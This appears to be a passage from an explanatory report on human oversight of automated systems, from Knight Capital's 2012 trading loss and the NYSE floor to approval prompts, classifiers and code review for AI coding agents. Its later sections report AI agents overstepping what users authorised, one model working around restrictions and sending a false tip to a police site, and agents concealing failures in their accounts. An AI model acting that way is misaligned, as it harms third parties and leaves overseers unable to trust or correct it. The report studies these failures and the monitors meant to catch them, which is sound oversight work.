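When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the flag made the eighth server run Power Peg. Because the counter had been moved, the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight had received 212 customer orders, but it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million.

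Knight was making almost 1,500 trades a second, so even if each approval took only a second, it would have needed about 1,500 people to approve them all. But it had two good opportunities to catch the error without examining any trades. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

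At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen relied entirely on people to notice trouble. It gave no alarms, didn't show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Even so, people saw almost immediately that something was wrong, but they didn't disconnect the router while they looked for the cause, so this wasn't the failure of attention that Mackworth studied.

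One attempt by Knight's staff to fix the problem made it worse. According to the SEC, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The staff probably suspected the new code because it was the most recent change, which is usually a sensible guess. But Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and they were testing their guess on a live market.

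If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, they passed the $2 million limit within the first second. The limit had no effect because Knight hadn't connected it to the router. Even an automatic limit of $200 million would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, and the loss would have been about $14 million if it had grown in proportion. Ordinary trading might have exceeded an automatic limit of $2 million, because the account also held positions from other sources, so that figure might have been too low. Someone would have had to choose a limit that would stop a disaster without interrupting normal trading too often.

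A person with a kill switch could also have saved most of the money. She could have done so without understanding the fault, as long as she was willing to risk stopping a working business by mistake. Knight's router normally carried about 1% of American share trading, so an unnecessary stop would have annoyed many customers. That may be why people hesitate to press such a switch, and it is a good reason to decide beforehand how large a loss justifies pressing it.

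### The rules before and after Knight

The SEC had already adopted the most relevant rule, the **market access rule**, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. According to the SEC, Knight's certificate for 2012 was defective because it didn't say that they did. The certificate was meant to make a senior person responsible for the controls, but that person couldn't learn from it whether the limits were connected to any system.

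In October 2013 Knight, which had by then merged with another trading firm, agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. This was the first case under the market access rule, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, so the loss presumably frightened other brokers more.

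In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and certain other central market institutions to test their systems and report failures. It doesn't cover ordinary brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule that Knight broke therefore remains the main one governing brokers' own limits.

### What people do on the New York floor

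The NYSE is the only American exchange that still trades shares on a physical floor. Computers match nearly all of the orders that arrive during the day, so people often call the floor a relic. The people who work there do most of their distinctive work at the opening and closing auctions.

Each stock listed on the NYSE has a **designated market maker**, a firm that runs its auctions and must keep offering to buy and sell it. Floor brokers trade for clients, such as investment funds, and can decide when to trade and at what price.

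An auction collects orders and then trades them all at a single price. Suppose that at $50 buyers want 900,000 shares and sellers offer 600,000. A higher price would attract more sellers and put off some buyers, and the market maker may supply some of the missing shares herself. Getting the price right matters because funds use closing prices to value their holdings. *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) reports that the closing auction accounts for more than a tenth of the day's trading.

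Most investors had to send their orders for the closing auction by 3:50 p.m., ten minutes before it took place. Floor brokers could enter, change or cancel a special order called a D-Order until 3:59:50. Until 3:55, the exchange also left D-Orders out of its published estimate of the auction price. Floor brokers therefore had more time than other traders and, for five minutes, better information.

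### The closure of March 2020

The NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020, after people at the exchange tested positive for COVID-19, and continued trading electronically. Earlier closures, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during Hurricane Sandy, had stopped all trading on the exchange. Because trading continued without the floor in 2020, researchers could study what the floor contributed.

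Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, an exchange with no floor, before and after the closure. If trading costs rose from 10 cents to 15 on Nasdaq and from 10 to 16 on the NYSE, this method would attribute one cent to the loss of the floor and the other five to whatever affected both exchanges. (These figures are only an illustration.)

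They found that the closure made trading on the NYSE worse relative to Nasdaq. The spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell at a given moment, widened. Pricing errors, temporary departures of a share's price from its estimated true value, rose by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). An earlier draft of their paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions.

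Brogaard and colleagues think people on the floor exchange information in person that electronic systems don't carry. For example, a broker might learn from a conversation that another client wants to sell a large block of shares. Roesch also points to the latitude clients give brokers.

Even a rise of a few percent in pricing errors adds up on an exchange because so many shares trade. If the floor saved investors a tenth of a cent on each of a billion shares a day, the total would be about $250 million a year, enough to pay the salaries of many brokers.

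### Whether the pandemic explains the result

The floor closed at a bad time for the share market. SIFMA (2020), a securities industry trade association, reports that the market had just had its worst quarter since the financial crisis. The comparison with Nasdaq removes the effects of panic only if panic affected NYSE and Nasdaq shares equally. The NYSE lists more banks and oil companies, while Nasdaq lists more technology companies, and the pandemic affected these industries very differently. Matching each NYSE share with a similar Nasdaq share reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

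Brogaard and colleagues also used the floor's two-stage reopening. Floor brokers began to return on 26 May, in reduced numbers, while the market makers worked remotely until June. The separate stages make the pandemic a less convincing explanation, because a confounding event would have to affect the two exchanges differently on several dates. Conditions were still far from normal, however. *The Post-Floor Closure Debrief*, by the brokerage firm CAPIS, reports that spreads on S&P 500 shares had improved since March but were still 53% wider than in January, and warns against attributing the change to the floor alone.

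Closing the trading floor didn't replace people with machines throughout the NYSE, because market makers still supervised their trading remotely. The study therefore provides better evidence about the value of having people together on a floor than about the value of having people involved at all.

NYSE was quick to claim success when the brokers returned. It reported that on the first day, prices in its opening auctions strayed 5% less than in the previous week, while those on Nasdaq strayed 1% more, but one day's figures are very weak evidence. Floor brokers handled more than 27% of the shares traded when Hertz and the airline LATAM opened late that day after regulatory halts. Both companies had just filed for bankruptcy, and investors may well want a person's judgement on such shares even if they are happy to leave ordinary ones to a computer.

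Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reports that closing the NYSE's trading floor didn't significantly reduce the exchange's share of trading. Investors may not have missed the floor much. But an investor who needs the official closing price has little choice about where to trade, because the exchange that lists a share gets nearly all the orders for its closing auction.

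### The closing auction without floor brokers

Hu and Murphy studied the same closure and found that the closing auction generally improved. During the closure, the proportion of the auction's final volume that was already matched in the exchange's 3:55 p.m. preview rose from 56% to 84%. The gap between the preview price and the final price shrank by about 31%. Nasdaq's auctions showed no significant change, and the NYSE's improvements disappeared when the floor reopened.

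Part of this improvement was inevitable, because a preview at 3:55 will be closer to the final result if floor brokers can't add orders in the last ten minutes. The auction can also produce a bad price even when the preview is perfectly accurate.

Closing prices are better evidence. From 2011 to 2018, about two thirds of the price change in an NYSE closing auction reversed by the next morning's opening auction, compared with one third on Nasdaq. A change that reverses overnight probably came from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers, so somebody paid too much or received too little. The final version of *Vestigial Tails?*, published in *Management Science*, links these reversals to unusually large last-minute imbalances and finds that the closure supports the view that the NYSE's auction design causes them.

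Both studies can be right. Brogaard and colleagues mainly measured the cost and accuracy of trading, including trading around the auctions, while Hu and Murphy measured the closing auction itself. Market makers must offer narrow spreads all day, and some of them also have floor brokers. Hu and Murphy suggest that the brokers' privileges may partly subsidise these market makers. If so, investors in the closing auction are paying for better prices at other times.

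The exchange has its own reason to keep the arrangement. It can charge more than twice as much for a D-Order as for an ordinary closing order, and Hu and Murphy estimate that this brought in an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. The exchange could accept late orders without a floor by letting every investor send them electronically until 3:59:50, but it would then find it harder to justify the higher fee.

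### Software on the floor

In 2019 floor brokers still entered about 35% of the orders in the closing auction by hand. On 29 August 2025 they switched to entering D-Orders only through outside software that automates the process. Lichoulas (2025), an NYSE data scientist, reports in *NYSE Closing Auction* that D-Orders made up roughly 60% of the volume waiting for the auction shortly before the close that September.

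The software lets brokers wait longer. As its share of D-Orders rose from 69% to 100% between August 2024 and September 2025, the share of D-Orders entered in the last ten seconds before the deadline rose from about 4% to 13%. Lichoulas says this happened because the software reduced operational risk, which presumably includes the risk that a hurried broker mistypes an order or misses the deadline.

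A floor broker may still advise a client, set the price and decide how long to wait, so the role still has a function, unlike the Korean umpire's role in calling balls and strikes. But software now enters the order, which once required a person on the floor. The client still has to go through a floor broker to use the later deadline.

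## Approving the work of software agents

Stock exchanges could not have people approve each trade because computers trade too fast. Coding agents are AI programs that write and change software in many steps. They are slow enough for a person to approve each step, and at first their makers asked people to do so. During 2026 Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, replaced most of these approvals with an automatic check. People still review much of the finished code, but agents can now produce it faster than people can read it.

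### Where people check a coding agent

A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that carries out the model's instructions. Reid and colleagues describe its work as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers tax twice. The agent searches the shop's code for the tax calculation, edits a file and runs the tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right answers. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and edits the file again. After perhaps 50 steps, it submits the change.

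A **permission prompt** stops the agent before an action and asks the user to allow it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, under which the agent asked before changing any file or running any command. Commands can do almost anything on a computer, including deleting a database or sending passwords to a stranger.

**Code review** comes at the end, when a programmer reads the proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. Programmers reviewed each other's work long before AI. Unlike prompts, which guard against damage the agent does while it works, review guards against faults in what it has made.

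### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts to approve the agent's actions, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most prompts concern harmless actions, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted before starting work. This suggests they pay more attention to plans, though they may also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

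To find out whether people were reading the approval prompts, Anthropic planted errors in them, much as airports project fake guns into X-ray images. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

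People refused only six commands that the automatic check allowed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, at a cost of $0.25, and a dangerous command does $10,000 of harm. Prompts alone would then be worth their cost if more than about one action in 5,400 was dangerous, but adding them to the automatic check would be worth it only if more than about one in 230 was. These estimates leave out the cost of delay, which can be large if the agent stops for approval shortly after its user goes to lunch.

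The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Programmers call this **approval fatigue**. But tiredness was not the main reason they missed 83% of the commands at the start. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and some may not have understood what the commands would do. An engineer protecting her own company's database would presumably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default. Still, the testers' detection rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match the automatic check.

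Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already, at some point, turned prompts off or told the program not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Those sessions had no check before the automatic one was introduced.

### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic's new arrangement, called auto mode, sorts actions by how much harm they could do.

| Action | Check |
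|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | None |
| Editing files inside the project | None at the time, because people can review and undo the edits later |
| Most commands, and changes outside the project | An automatic classifier |
| Sending code or passwords to outsiders | The classifier should always block it |
| Any action after repeated blocks | The user |

The classifier is another AI model that checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks the actions it flags. In tests described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way.

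The second pass also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the two passes together missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. In one incident from the company's log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. The user is better placed than the classifier to catch such an error because she knows which job she meant, but she can catch it only if she reads the prompt.

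Some of the evidence for auto mode is weaker than it looks, because false alarms could also explain it. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. At the false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they follow that advice, the riskiest work happens under manual approval, so those sessions could have a higher rate of harm even if the approvals help prevent it.

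Companies can also run an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which it can't reach anything valuable. Like the limits that brokers set before trading starts, a sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention. But an agent that can't reach the company's network can't do work that requires the network, and somebody has to configure each exception.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code in August 2026 and began extending it to most of its other apps in late October.

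### Code review as a queue

Removing the prompts gives reviewers more work. Anthropic reports that business users in auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, although the people who adopted it may have been more productive already. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs agents overnight, and its engineers find finished changes waiting for review in the morning.

The volume of AI-written code has grown quickly. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, and human developers review that code. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production systems, and that the company's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a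 day as in 2024.

A programmer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic has already added the code to its systems, so its review process has evidently changed. People may spend longer on review, read less carefully, or leave part of the reading to machines. The amount of code is also an imperfect measure of useful work. In an internal survey, the typical Anthropic employee estimated that AI had raised output fourfold, and the company thinks even this is probably too high.

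There is less evidence on waiting times and defects than on volume. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). It found that developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time per pull request rose by 91%. If both figures are averages for the same teams, those teams had almost four times as many changes under review at any moment.

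Faros AI also found that pull requests were 154% larger and that bugs per developer rose by 9%. With twice as many changes, each two and a half times as large, reviewers had five times as much code to read. Review time, which includes waiting, rose by less than the size of the changes, so reviewers probably spent less time on each line. The increase in bugs is small compared with the increase in code. But these are correlations reported by a company that sells a remedy, and the count excludes bugs that nobody has found yet.

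The programmer Armin Ronacher argued in *The Final Bottleneck*, in February 2026, that when a queue's input grows faster than its output, the result is an accumulating failure. Writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so teams could usually keep up, but some no longer can. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about five months of full-time work to review them. By then, many would no longer fit the code because it would have changed, and the people who submitted them might have lost interest.

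One of Ronacher's answers is to limit the input. The open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops taking contributions altogether. This is easy for a volunteer project, which has no obligation to accept strangers' work, but a company that did the same would lose some of the speed it bought the agents for.

The other answer is to accept the pace and stop trying to read everything. Machines would review the machines' code, and people would approve the results in the morning without really checking them. Ronacher finds this unappealing because he thinks machines can't carry responsibility, so somebody must understand what they produce. He compares the change to one in the textile industry, where responsibility for bad cloth passed from the weaver to the factory. He admits he doesn't know how programmers would make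 such a system work.

Machine review would also make the human reviewer's task harder, because the faults that remained would be rarer and perhaps subtler. If the same model wrote and reviewed the code, it might well miss the same fault twice. A company could test the machine and the person by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many each catches.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

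Amazon reportedly required more human approval in response to problems with AI-assisted work. In early March 2026, its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure in which customers couldn't check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted the phrase before the meeting where managers were to discuss it.

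The newspaper also reported on an email about the meeting from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology. According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), under the new safeguards, AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior ones.

Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

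Amazon does seem to have tightened its checks in some way. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" and quotes Treadwell as saying that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. Both accounts could be largely true if Amazon slowed all changes to those systems, whether or not AI had helped write them.

In December 2025, a tool that shows customers of Amazon's cloud service what they are spending failed in one region. A senior employee, quoted by the Financial Times and then by The Stack, said that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages that followed "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon blames an engineer's misconfigured access controls and says that any tool could have caused the same problem. It acknowledges that it made peer review mandatory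 for access to live systems after the failure.

Senior sign-off might have prevented the wiki mistake if the senior engineer had known that the advice was out of date. If she had looked only at the change, it might have seemed reasonable. Limiting how far one mistake can spread would have helped even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

Such a rule would also make changes wait for senior engineers, who are among a company's scarcest staff. If five juniors each submit four AI-assisted changes a day to a senior engineer, and she spends 15 minutes on each, she will spend five hours a day on approvals. If agents double the juniors' output, she'll need ten. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October, though it's unclear how many of those people could have reviewed code.

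### Whether the human role is vestigial yet

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. A programmer who tells an agent that it is fixing the wrong problem changes the result, so her role still serves a purpose. But the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers find faults in finished changes, and it presumably includes changes where a programmer added one sentence of advice as well as those where she rewrote half the code. The other 12% of changes needed no human help, but they weren't necessarily correct.

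OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring reliability. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of AI models to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

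An agent that fails at more than half of these tasks makes errors far more often than the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile, which was about one in 470 in the first worked example. Its individual steps can still look almost perfect. An agent that gets each step right 99.2% of the time will finish only about 45% of its 100-step tasks if any mistake ruins the result. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so their accuracy on steps predicts their success on tasks less exactly than this. But the way small errors accumulate helps explain why a person who approves single steps sees hardly anything wrong, while one who judges the whole result may reject it half the time.

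The permission prompt is therefore close to a nominal check, but people are still needed to set the task and judge the result. That may change quickly, since OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in November that AI's help in building better AI was behind the recent leap in Google's models. He also said that Google would keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control (Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

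Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 describes unintended actions that its models took on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

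These incidents prove that such failures happen outside artificial tests, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many actions the models took and how many failures nobody noticed. The incidents don't show that more approvals would have helped. A person might have stopped the false tip if she had read it, but the planted commands suggest that she might well have clicked "approve". Cutting off internet access removes the danger more reliably, but it makes the evaluations less like real use.

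### Why an agent's error rate is hard to measure

A hospital laboratory can check a blood analyser against control samples because the analyser makes the same measurement thousands of times, and each result is either close enough to the known value or not. Software agents are harder to check this way because they rarely do the same task twice, and many different programs may be acceptable answers to one request. Whether deleting a file is an error can depend on what the user meant by an instruction given an hour earlier.

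Reid and colleagues distinguish success under test conditions from reliability, which requires an agent to succeed consistently when it repeats a task. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the result, and agents can lose track of a long task. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their actions and conceal failures, so an agent's own report cannot replace checking.

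Software is easier to check than most other work. A computer can run a program's tests within minutes, whereas a lawyer may have to read an entire contract to find a mistake. Reid and colleagues consider this one reason agents have improved fastest at programming. But tests cover only the faults somebody thought to test for. For example, a program can pass every test of its tax calculations while sending customers' addresses to the wrong company.

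The best collections of real errors are also small and selective. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The collection could not include actions that nobody noticed, so the classifier's 17% miss rate is weak evidence of how often it would miss the errors that are hardest to see.

An agent can also change before anybody finishes measuring it. If an expert needs half an hour to check each task, checking the 30,000 tasks without an error needed to show an error rate below one in 10,000 would take 15,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 45 people. According to Mathur, Google released four new versions of its Gemini models within a few months. Results for an old version are some guide to a new one, but the new version needs its own tests, as a laboratory's replacement analyser would.

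### Goals, tests and audits

Many of these problems suggest that people should spend their time deciding what the agent should do, what it may touch and which tests the result must pass. These decisions use knowledge the agent lacks, and a person makes them once per task instead of 50 times. The tests then run on every change, and repetition doesn't make them less reliable.

Reviewers could audit a random sample of changes for faults that the tests miss. If a team produces 200 changes a day and a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing everything takes 100 hours a day, while reviewing a random 5% takes five. Over a month of 20 working days, the reviewers would examine 200 changes. They would find about two with serious faults if the fault rate were 1%, and about ten if it rose to 5%. The audit would prevent few faults directly, but the team would probably notice the increase. For code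 that controls payments or medical equipment, a month is too long to wait, so somebody should still read every change.

Mitchell and colleagues object that checking results is not enough. Developers can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so they can't test them all beforehand, and some mistakes can't be undone by the time anyone sees the result. People therefore have to supervise agents while the agents are working. Present designs make this very hard, because the user must pursue her own goal, grant permissions, judge the agent's accuracy and foresee the consequences of its actions, all at once.

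Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants people to concentrate on plans and tests, since these developers already did so and trusted both too much. Mitchell and colleagues want the developers of agents to build in pauses at important moments and help users recover their understanding of what the agent has done. They also want employers to train people to recognise fatigue.

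Their argument and Anthropic's data both indicate that routine prompts work badly, but they point to different conclusions about whether better prompts could make live supervision work. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this, because Anthropic compared the automatic check only with the existing prompts. But the testers' poor results early in their sessions suggest that reducing fatigue would not be enough. Researchers could repeat the experiment with prompts that appear only before irreversible actions and explain in plain words what the user stands to lose. If people still approved most of the dangerous commands, companies would have little reason to rely on live approval.

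Mitchell and colleagues' concern about lost skill also applies to people who only set goals and write tests. Writing a good test requires knowing how programs fail, and programmers have mostly learned this by writing and reading code. Random audits would preserve some of that practice, because the auditor has to read the whole change.
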